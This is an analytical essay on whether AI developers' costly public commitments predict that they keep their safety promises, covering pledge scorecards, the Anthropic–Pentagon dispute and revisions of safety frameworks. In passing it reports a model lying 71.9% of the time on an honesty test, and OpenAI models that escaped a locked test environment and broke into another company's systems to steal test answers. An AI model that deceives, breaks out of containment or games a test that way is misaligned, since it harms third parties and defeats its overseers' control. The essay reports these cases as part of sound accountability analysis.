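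These results are good evidence that some sacrifices reveal character, but the experiments used small sums and a gap of minutes between the two stages, and people knew that their partners would see their first choice. Sharing money with a stranger is also almost the same act as returning money to a partner, so it isn't surprising that one predicted the other. Jordan and colleagues mention earlier work by Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand, who found that willingness to cooperate carried over from one game to another but that willingness to punish was unrelated to trustworthiness.

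### The quality that made it cheap

In the example of the two developers, one gave up less by refusing the contract because it disliked the work. An observer can infer that dislike from the refusal. The example assumed that the company that disliked military work was also the one that kept its safety promises. If dislike of military work is no more common among promise-keepers than among promise-breakers, an observer learns nothing about promises from the refusal, however much money the company lost. Spence makes this point in a footnote about education, which may be a signal for some jobs and not for others because its cost can be correlated with one kind of ability and not with another.

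Several qualities could make it easier for a company to defy a government, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. One is having leaders who aren't afraid of officials. Such leaders will probably resist official pressure again, but companies are usually tempted to shorten their safety tests when a competitor is about to release a better model, and courage towards officials does little to help them resist that temptation.

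Concern about one harm is similarly weak evidence that a developer will keep its promises about others. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* reports the view of Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, that since its first safety policy Anthropic has focused on possible catastrophes and neglected the harm that today's chatbots do through ordinary errors. If she is right, a sacrifice that Anthropic makes out of fear of catastrophe is a reason to expect it to keep its promises about biological weapons, but a much weaker reason to expect the same of its promises about fraud, which criminals have used Claude to help commit.

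Giving up the same amount of money is easier for a richer company. A $200 million contract is 5% of a year's sales for a company that sells $4 billion and 40% for one that sells $500 million. The richer company can afford to refuse the contract even if it cares less about the reason for refusing, so an observer should compare the price with the company's means. Employees also affect the price. If many engineers would resign over military work, refusing it may be the least expensive choice even for leaders who have no objection to it. Such a company may well keep the promises its engineers care about and can check, and neglect the others.

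A company's reluctance to break its word would carry over to its other promises. A company that refuses a contract because it had publicly ruled out that kind of work is acting partly to stay consistent, so outsiders have more reason to trust it than if it had made no earlier promise. They still can't see how much of the refusal came from that reluctance and how much from dislike of the work. Rosenstock adds that the people who write a pledge can mean it, and the pledge can still be useless for predicting what their company will do.

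A developer that wants to keep all its promises may still lack the skill to keep the hardest ones. Rosenstock uses the philosopher Karen Jones's definition of trustworthiness, under which a person is trustworthy only in a particular domain, and only if competent in it. Protecting model weights from a foreign intelligence service takes a great deal of technical skill, and turning down a contract takes none. A developer could therefore give up a fortune out of sincere concern for safety and still fail to keep its promise to protect its model weights.

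## How well have AI developers kept their safety promises?

To judge whether a costly commitment predicts that a developer will keep its other promises, an outsider first needs to know how often developers keep such promises. Researchers have compared what companies published with what they had pledged, and an advocacy group has asked experts to grade companies' safety practices. Watchdogs and journalists have also collected cases in which a company seems to have broken its word. This evidence shows that the rate differs enormously from one kind of promise to another, though it doesn't produce one reliable overall figure.

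### Sixteen companies and eight pledges

The most careful count, by Wang and colleagues, covers the eight White House pledges of 2023. They divided the pledges into 30 smaller requirements, or indicators, using the pledges' own wording. The pledge to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. Two researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies 1 or 0 on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

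The average company scored 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with the safety of the most advanced models, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

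Scores varied even more between promises than between companies. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they have a commercial reason to do anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government, and only those two showed that they tested for every kind of risk on the White House list. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

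### Why 52% is not the chance that a company keeps its word

Companies that complied without publishing evidence scored zero, although only one of the eight pledges, the one on public reporting, required them to publish anything. This matters most for security, because a company that described its defences in detail would help thieves. Nobody knows what share of kept promises companies publish evidence for. If it is 80%, a score of 52% means that they keep 65% of their promises. If it is 60%, they keep 87%.

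Other features of the scoring make companies look better than they are. Wang and colleagues gave the point to any company that met a minimum standard, even if it also undermined the pledge. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Eight companies received full marks for watermarking (marking AI-generated images and sound so that people can recognise them) because their main models produce neither. Without those marks, the overall average would be about 49%.

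The score also gives every indicator the same weight, so a company gains as much for publishing a list of prohibited uses as for setting up a programme to catch insiders stealing its models. Because nobody scored the companies before they signed, the results can't show how much they would have done without the pledges.

Companies tend to judge themselves more generously. Meta claimed to have fulfilled its information-sharing pledge by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited a program that pays outsiders to report security flaws, but did not say that it covered the company's AI systems. The 52% is therefore best read as the share of promised actions that an outsider could confirm, based on one team's interpretation of some vague promises.

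### Safety research and model security

The same scores provide a small, direct test of whether a visible good deed predicts that a company will keep another promise. One indicator is whether a company advances AI safety research, which benefits everyone and is easy to see. Protecting model weights is a separate promise that is hard to check from outside. If contributing to research predicted keeping that promise, the companies that earned the research point should also have done well on security.

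| | Some evidence of protecting weights | No evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earned the safety research point | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Did not earn it | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 11 | 16 |

Seven of the twelve companies that earned the research point (Apple, Cohere, IBM, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce and Scale AI) scored zero on protecting weights. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) showed some protection, so safety research was not a reliable sign of good security.

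The research point was still slightly informative. Some evidence of security was found at 31% of all the companies and 42% of those with the research point, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. But if research and security were unrelated, all five companies with some evidence of security would still be among the twelve with the research point almost one time in five by chance.

Palantir's zero is debatable. As far as Wang and colleagues know, the company doesn't develop frontier models, so they gave it full marks by default in their detailed table but listed it among the zeros in their summary. That is why the average for weight security appears as 23% in one place and 17% in another. Leaving Palantir out barely changes the comparison.

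The deed tested here is also fairly cheap. Scale AI earned the research point with a set of test questions about dangerous knowledge, and Cohere earned it partly by funding a grant programme. The result might be different for a company that gave up a large contract. Because security work is by nature less public than research, some of the seven zeros may reflect discretion rather than neglect, and the true link could be stronger than the table suggests.

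Membership of the Frontier Model Forum was a much better guide to a company's security. Five of its six members, all except Meta, showed some protection of their model weights, and none of the other ten companies did. That gives a likelihood ratio of 11, though choosing a predictor after seeing the results tends to exaggerate its accuracy. The members are mostly large, leading companies with valuable models and the staff to guard them. Joining the forum didn't require much sacrifice, so this suggests that a company's resources and position were a better guide to its security for an outsider than its good works were.

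### The 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026 is broader, grading nine companies from A to F in six areas. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents, test results and a survey of the companies, and sorted it into 37 indicators across the six areas. Seven outside researchers and governance experts then graded each company in each area against an absolute standard, so every company could have failed. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

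The Future of Life Institute's scorecard includes the following grades.

| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D | D | D |
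| DeepSeek | F | D | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | F | D- |

These grades measure the quality of a company's safety practices, not whether it keeps its promises. A company could fully follow a weak framework and still get a D. Mistral came last partly because it had published no full framework, which also meant it had fewer promises to keep.

The four companies with the highest grades, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some had made pausing depend on what competitors do. This was probably their most expensive promise, and their better overall practice did not stop them from retreating from it.

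The institute also concluded that the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. It called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This is a judgement, and readers who trust the companies more may reasonably see a smaller gap between what they say and what they do.

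The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that it has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights and let customers add their own safety controls. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, and all four finished in the bottom five. Not answering may have lowered their scores, or companies with little to report may be less likely to reply.

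The finding about pause pledges depends much less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework. The ranking also has some support from Wang and colleagues, who put OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in nearly the same order using evidence that ended 17 months earlier. Differences between these companies therefore seem to last, although both rankings favor companies that publish more.

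### Breaking a rule

Scorecards give little detail about how companies fail to keep their promises. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes cases from 2025 and 2026 in which companies ignored, evaded or changed their own rules. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to developers' safety policies and openly criticizes the developers.

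xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, supplied the clearest case of a broken rule because its rule contained a number. In the safety framework that xAI (2025) published on 20 August, the company set a condition for releasing a model. The model had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test in which researchers compare what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says when they ask neutrally. Six days later, in xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the company reported that its new coding model had lied 71.9% of the time.

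xAI explained that it had built the model for programming and didn't expect many people to use it as a general assistant, so the result raised no serious concern. Elsewhere in the same document, it acknowledged that people could use the model for general chat. Gallagher adds that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that carries out tasks by itself. xAI did have a possible defence, since it had written into its framework that the benefits of a particular type of release might outweigh the risks found by one test. It did not use that defence, and the model card contains no mention of the limit.

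AI Lab Watch, a watchdog run by Zach Stein-Perlman, noticed the breach. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* said that xAI had never directly acknowledged it, and Stein-Perlman complained in The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that the company was trying to break its policy quietly. His complaint is a little harsh, because outsiders could not have spotted the breach if xAI had not published both the limit and the score.

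xAI's later models did better. Grok 4.1 Thinking came in just under the limit at 49%, according to Gallagher. In December, xAI kept the same limit in a new version of its framework. In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) put that model's rate at 27% on a modified version of the test, against 43% for the older Grok 4. Of these three releases after the rule took effect, two complied.

### Rereading a rule

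OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* that it would treat a new coding model as High in cybersecurity, the first time it had done so for any release. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level, but it couldn't rule that out and applied the label as a precaution. A visible precaution like this might lead an outsider to trust OpenAI's other promises.

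A High rating in cybersecurity also triggers safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the wording of its framework ambiguous. OpenAI said it needed these safeguards only when a model combined High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said its tests had not shown such autonomy, its internal experts agreed, and it was confident it had obeyed the law.

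Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found them unambiguous. Gallagher reports that two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion. Calvin has a connection to the index, because Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, was one of the institute's seven reviewers.

OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. It went without the extra safeguards despite this uncertainty, although it had assumed the worst when it couldn't be sure about the model's hacking ability. There was some basis for the difference, since the model had passed all three of OpenAI's warning tests for hacking and had not shown autonomy on the substitute tests. Even so, OpenAI could have amended the framework beforehand. It instead explained its reading of the rule in the report that accompanied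 the model, so outsiders learned of that reading only after the rule had become inconvenient.

The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny whether it was investigating. No independent body decides such disputes before a release, so anyone counting kept promises has to either leave this one unresolved or judge it themselves.

Events in July 2026 weakened OpenAI's argument, at least for its newer models. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The models reportedly worked on their own for days, which looks very much like long-range autonomy. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now.

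A larger question was whether the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Several experts thought so, according to Nolan's later report, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*. Johnston agreed on a plain reading but conceded that the point was arguable. To count as Critical, a model that finds unknown security flaws must find them at "all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish its findings.

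### Saying that a rule does not apply

Google offered a different kind of defence when it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems, on 12 February 2026. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its safety framework to run new risk tests whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

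Gallagher's group asked whether Google had published any new tests. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing tests covered it. When the group asked again, Google said that it had done further safety testing and had found no reason to hold the update back. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed within days, and Google published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had probably been running on the new model all along.

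This case rests on one critic's account, and the conclusion about the hidden model is only an inference. A company can also get a much higher score from an existing model by letting it think for longer. But the rule as Gallagher quotes it depends on performance, and the score had more than doubled, so Google's first reply didn't settle whether the rule applied. If its second reply is accurate, Google may have kept its promise to test, but outsiders couldn't tell at launch because they saw neither the tests nor the results.

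### Changing a rule

A company can also rewrite its rules, as xAI (2026) did in the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026. It dropped its numerical limits on dishonesty and on how often its models could answer forbidden questions about biology and chemistry. xAI still promises to release a model only if the model's risks are acceptable, but the final decision now reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

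xAI had no obvious need to escape the old limit, since Grok 4.20 had met it comfortably two months earlier. A single score on a single test is also a crude measure of whether a model is safe, and a company could have good reasons to consider more evidence. The change still took something away from outsiders. AI Lab Watch caught the breach in 2025 by comparing two published numbers, and nobody can do that with an overall judgement.

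How often AI developers have kept their safety promises depends on how one counts promises that a company withdrew or reinterpreted, as it does for the corporate emissions targets that disappeared. If those promises don't count as broken, xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 is the only plain breach among the cases here. Counting them adds OpenAI, Google and all the developers that weakened their pause pledges.

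### A starting figure

These cases can't show what percentage of their promises companies keep, because watchdogs look for failures and have no reason to record kept promises. Companies that publish detailed rules also give critics more to check. For example, xAI's numerical limit exposed it to an accusation that Mistral could not face because it had no full framework.

An outsider can estimate whether a developer will keep a promise from the record on promises of the same kind. For a promise to publish something, a reasonable starting estimate is well above half. Every signatory of the White House pledges reported its models' capabilities, and 60% of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published the framework they promised. For promises about internal security, outsiders could confirm only about one requirement in six, though the true rate could be far higher. For a promise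 to stop or delay a major model at the company's own expense, the starting estimate should be well below half, since all four of the highest-graded developers softened that promise. This last estimate is the least certain, because companies have had to act on very few such promises.

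## What followed the costliest public commitments of AI developers?

Only a few AI developers have made public commitments that required large sacrifices, or could have. Google renounced AI weapons in 2018, Anthropic held back its first model in 2022, and OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research in 2023. In February 2026 Anthropic defied the Pentagon, and in October the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from a model's training. All of these commitments except Moonshot's are old enough for outsiders to see what the company did next.

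### Google's ban on weapons

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract. That June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. In October Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the certifications the contract required, so the principles may have cost it much less than $10 billion.

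Google kept the ban for almost seven years, though it resumed selling cloud services to the Pentagon during that time. On 4 February 2025 it deleted the list of uses it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and a colleague justified the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should win. OpenAI had dropped its ban on military work a year earlier, and Meta and Anthropic had begun offering models to US defence agencies. The ban was therefore costing Google more business than it had in 2018.

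Google's record on other promises in those years was mixed. It published its safety framework in May 2024, just before companies at the Seoul summit promised to write such frameworks. In March 2025, seven weeks after it dropped the weapons ban, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report on the model's abilities and risks, and took about three weeks to publish a short one. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which it denied. Competition probably explains both the dropped ban and the late report better than either explains the other, since Google's hurry to catch OpenAI gave it reason to seek military customers and to release its model before the report was ready.

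### Anthropic's first model

Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Anthropic said it had used the model for safety research and released it once the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner treated the delay as a costly signal in their 2023 report.

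Many people drew the broader conclusion that Anthropic would never push the frontier of what AI can do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he had this impression himself, that others based major life decisions on it, and that Anthropic did nothing to correct it. He quotes Ruben Bloom, who says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company was committed to staying behind the frontier. By early 2026, Mowshowitz considered Anthropic's models very clearly at the frontier.

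Anthropic's defenders say it never made this promise, and the evidence that it did consists mostly of private conversations. The people who felt misled had inferred a lasting policy from a single sacrifice. The delay showed how Anthropic behaved as a young company with few customers, before any rival had launched a popular chatbot. It showed much less about what the company would do once those conditions changed, as both did within a year.

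Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a careful company can do more to move the rest of the industry towards safer practices if it is in the lead. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

### OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be spent over four years. The team's share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company bought more chips, but the pledge was still large at a time when every developer was short of them. OpenAI would have to provide almost all of the promised computing power later.

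OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Days later Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it 20%. OpenAI never published figures, so outsiders could not have learned of the shortfall without insiders' accounts.

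OpenAI nevertheless came first in Wang and colleagues' scoring of the White House pledges. Its broken computing pledge did not predict neglect of its promises to publish information, but may have been a reason to worry about testing. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The tests competed with the launch for time, much as the superalignment team had competed with products for chips, whereas publishing a report took little time and few chips.

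### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, now formally the Department of War, was about contract terms. The company had relaxed its rules for national security customers but still banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion, reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts, and that on 24 February he met Amodei and gave him until 27 February to accept it.

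Officials threatened to remove Claude from the department's systems and to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Amodei said in *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* that the government had previously reserved that label for US adversaries. Ford (2026) reported in *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use* that officials also threatened to use a Cold War law to force Anthropic to comply. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the label implied that Claude was a danger to the military, while forcing Anthropic to comply implied that Claude was essential to it.

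Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei said in a statement that today's systems were too unreliable to be used in autonomous weapons without human oversight, and that the department had not accepted the company's offer to help improve the systems. Anthropic did not object to such weapons in principle and said it supported every other lawful national security use, so the refusal is weak evidence of a general aversion to military work.

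The government responded at once. On 27 February President Donald Trump announced that Anthropic would be removed from all federal systems, and Hegseth ordered the designation, which he made formal on 3 March. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Because of the designation, Anthropic lost its own Pentagon contract and could not supply Claude for the systems that contractors ran for the department. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline.

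On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation against Anthropic by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "had ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, and Judge Henderson dissented. A federal court in California had already ruled against a parallel designation made under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic mainly argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice the law requires.

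The full court may well agree to hear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had sided with the executive. The September ruling still stood in mid-November. Anthropic could probably have ended the dispute at any time by accepting the department's terms but has instead spent nine months in court, so its refusal is more informative than a single announcement would have been.

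### What the refusal won

How much the refusal reveals also depends on what Anthropic gained from it. More than 300 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic is standing up to the US Department of War*. Anthropic competes with both companies for engineers, so the signatures suggest that the refusal helped its reputation among people it would like to hire. Claude also rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend, overtaking ChatGPT.

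The number of customers or recruits the refusal brought is much harder to estimate. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of a responsible practice the company was known for. He gives no figures for any particular practice, and he has an interest in saying that responsibility benefits a company. App downloads are a poor guide to revenue, since many people who install a free app never pay for it.

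Anthropic did not act as though it had wanted the fight for publicity. After someone leaked an internal post that Amodei had written within hours of the government's announcements, he apologised for it in a statement published by Anthropic and said the company did not want to escalate the dispute. The gains from refusing were also hard to foresee on 26 February, when the company faced an unprecedented label and the possible loss of its government business. I think the refusal was probably a real sacrifice when Anthropic made it, even if public support later made up for part of the loss.

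### The text of the pause commitment

On 24 February, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and dropped the pause commitment.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. Anthropic promised to stop building larger models, or to hold back their release, if it could not meet the requirements for a level. The promise had an exception for an "extreme emergency", which Williams and Freund explain as something like a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

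Anthropic broadened the exception in version 2.0, in October 2024. The company could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to act. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) nevertheless said that the company was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which was a firmer promise than the policy itself made.

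Anthropic also made smaller adjustments. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had fallen short of the first version in several ways. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied its stricter security standard to a model, it narrowed the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic was open about both episodes, which it lists in its published log of changes (Anthropic 2026), but in each case it relaxed a requirement that had proved hard to meet.

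In Version 3.0, Anthropic went much further and separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It moved protection of model weights against theft by foreign states into the industry list, along with the requirement for a strong argument that the most capable models are safe. It kept its existing safeguards and added a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists nonbinding safety goals, and public Risk Reports, due every three to six months, which assess the danger from its models.

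Anthropic also removed a threshold that it was close to reaching. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to argue in writing that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. On 10 February Anthropic said that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold but that ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, the new policy kept only a much higher threshold.

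### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had not worked at Anthropic when it made the original promise. He argues that a company can't know years in advance which safeguards will matter most, so a rigid promise may force it to do the wrong thing. He does not believe anyone can currently protect model weights against the most capable states, so keeping the promise could have meant stopping for years while less careful rivals went ahead. He also thinks the old policy gave Anthropic a motive to conclude that its models were safe, because admitting that one had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to stop. The February announcement about Opus 4.6 is a plausible example of that pressure.

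Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, agreed, saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and denying that the company had made a U-turn.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably as they studied it. They believe that Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, so the old promise meant less than it seemed to, and that it is better to say so openly than to leave in place a promise nobody will honour. They also value the Risk Reports, in which Anthropic explains why it went ahead with a model. But they think that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and that the world has lost a possible warning, since a real pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously.

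They and Karnofsky disagree about how well that alarm would have worked. He expects that in the present political climate a company that paused alone would look deluded and help its competitors. Nobody can settle this without an actual pause, but much of the case for the old promise depends on the answer.

Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to admit it would not keep the promise, and thanks it for doing so early, but he still thinks it broke a promise that people relied on. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, takes a similar view. He calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic should never have published it, but says that people who break promises should still be held accountable. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, often when he complained that Anthropic had moved to the frontier. One of them,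 Evan Hubinger, publicly rebuked a critic who doubted that the policy made clear when the company would pause. Hubinger replies that he was only describing where the policy's lines were, and never said that they could not move.

Drake Thomas, another employee, concedes much of this. He says that in 2023 and 2024 the policy and Anthropic's staff made the commitments sound far firmer than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgement. He also says the company follows its published policies while they are in force.

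Both sides can be right because they are judging different things. Apart from the small lapses it disclosed, Anthropic seems to have followed each version of the policy until it replaced it, and every version allowed for revision. But it did not use the exception it had written for itself, which would have meant saying publicly that AI had become dangerous and that its own models were part of the problem. In its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while others press on, "has not yet arisen", so the company withdrew the promise before it could be tested.

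In forecasting Anthropic's conduct, people's reasonable expectations matter more than whether the company technically complied. An employee who joined because of the pause commitment, or an official who held off on regulating because of it, was relying on Anthropic to pause, and the exception in the policy would have been little comfort to them.

### Which came first

Anthropic published the new policy two days before it refused Hegseth's terms, so the change cannot have been moral licensing, with the company feeling free to relax elsewhere because it had just stood up to the Pentagon. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025. Thomas recalls early discussion of something like it in January of that year, and says that drafts close to the final version had circulated among staff for at least three months.

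The reverse explanation, that Anthropic refused the Pentagon to make up for weakening its safety policy, is only a little more plausible. Hegseth chose the deadline, the two limits were older than the dispute, and the negotiations had already lasted months. Bad publicity about the policy change may have made it slightly harder for Anthropic to give in, but the company had strong reasons to refuse anyway.

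The more likely explanation is that the same leaders weighed two different questions and reached different answers. Anthropic said that it could not promise to pause because its competitors would not, yet it refused the Pentagon's terms when a competitor was ready to accept them. The difference may be due to how much Anthropic stood to lose. Refusing the Pentagon put one line of business at risk, while a pause lasting years could have ended Anthropic's position as a leading developer, which its leaders believe is what allows them to make AI safer. A company that reasons this way will make large sacrifices for its principles but is unlikely to make one that threatens that position.

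Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for the Pentagon refusal, and has more hope for a stand that a developer takes now than for one it promises to take later. He also quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who can recall only one exception to the rule that companies abandon safety promises when keeping them becomes expensive. The exception is Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind to sell it to Google, which promised an ethics board. Yudkowsky says Google then broke its side of the deal.

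### Anthropic's conduct since February

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times, but none of the revisions restored the promise to pause. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that the company was free to pause even when the policy didn't require it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.3 changed the definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still current on 2 December.

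Anthropic has done well on the goals it set itself. By April it had started the ambitious security research projects on its roadmap and completed a report on how better data retention could improve its safeguards. In October it reported meeting its goal of building an automated system that finds ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic was only moderately confident of meeting the goal when it set it, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic chose the goals and graded its own work.

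*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The company based this on what it expects of future models, and did not consider its newest model to have met the threshold by itself. Its current policy now requires it to pursue security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, and assess its models' behaviour systematically. The nearest equivalent threshold in the old policy would have required defences against state hackers that Karnofsky believes nobody could have built in time without stopping. That threshold concerned what a model could do, so it might not have applied yet. Still, this is the closest Anthropic has come to the situation for which it made the pause commitment.

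Three weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that no security incident prompted the decision. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company may extend the delay in January if it isn't satisfied with its progress, and that it is moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Amodei proposes a legal minimum wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for a significantly more powerful model.

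Anthropic had given up its promise to pause, and no published rule obliged it to make this short pause, which it can end whenever it likes. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, though rumours of a breakthrough in codebreaking had spread that weekend and may have helped. The rise doesn't prove that the pause did the company no harm, but it makes the pause weaker evidence than one that had visibly hurt the company.

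Mowshowitz promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at important cost to itself. A six-week pause is probably too short to meet that test, though the pause might meet it if extended a second time.

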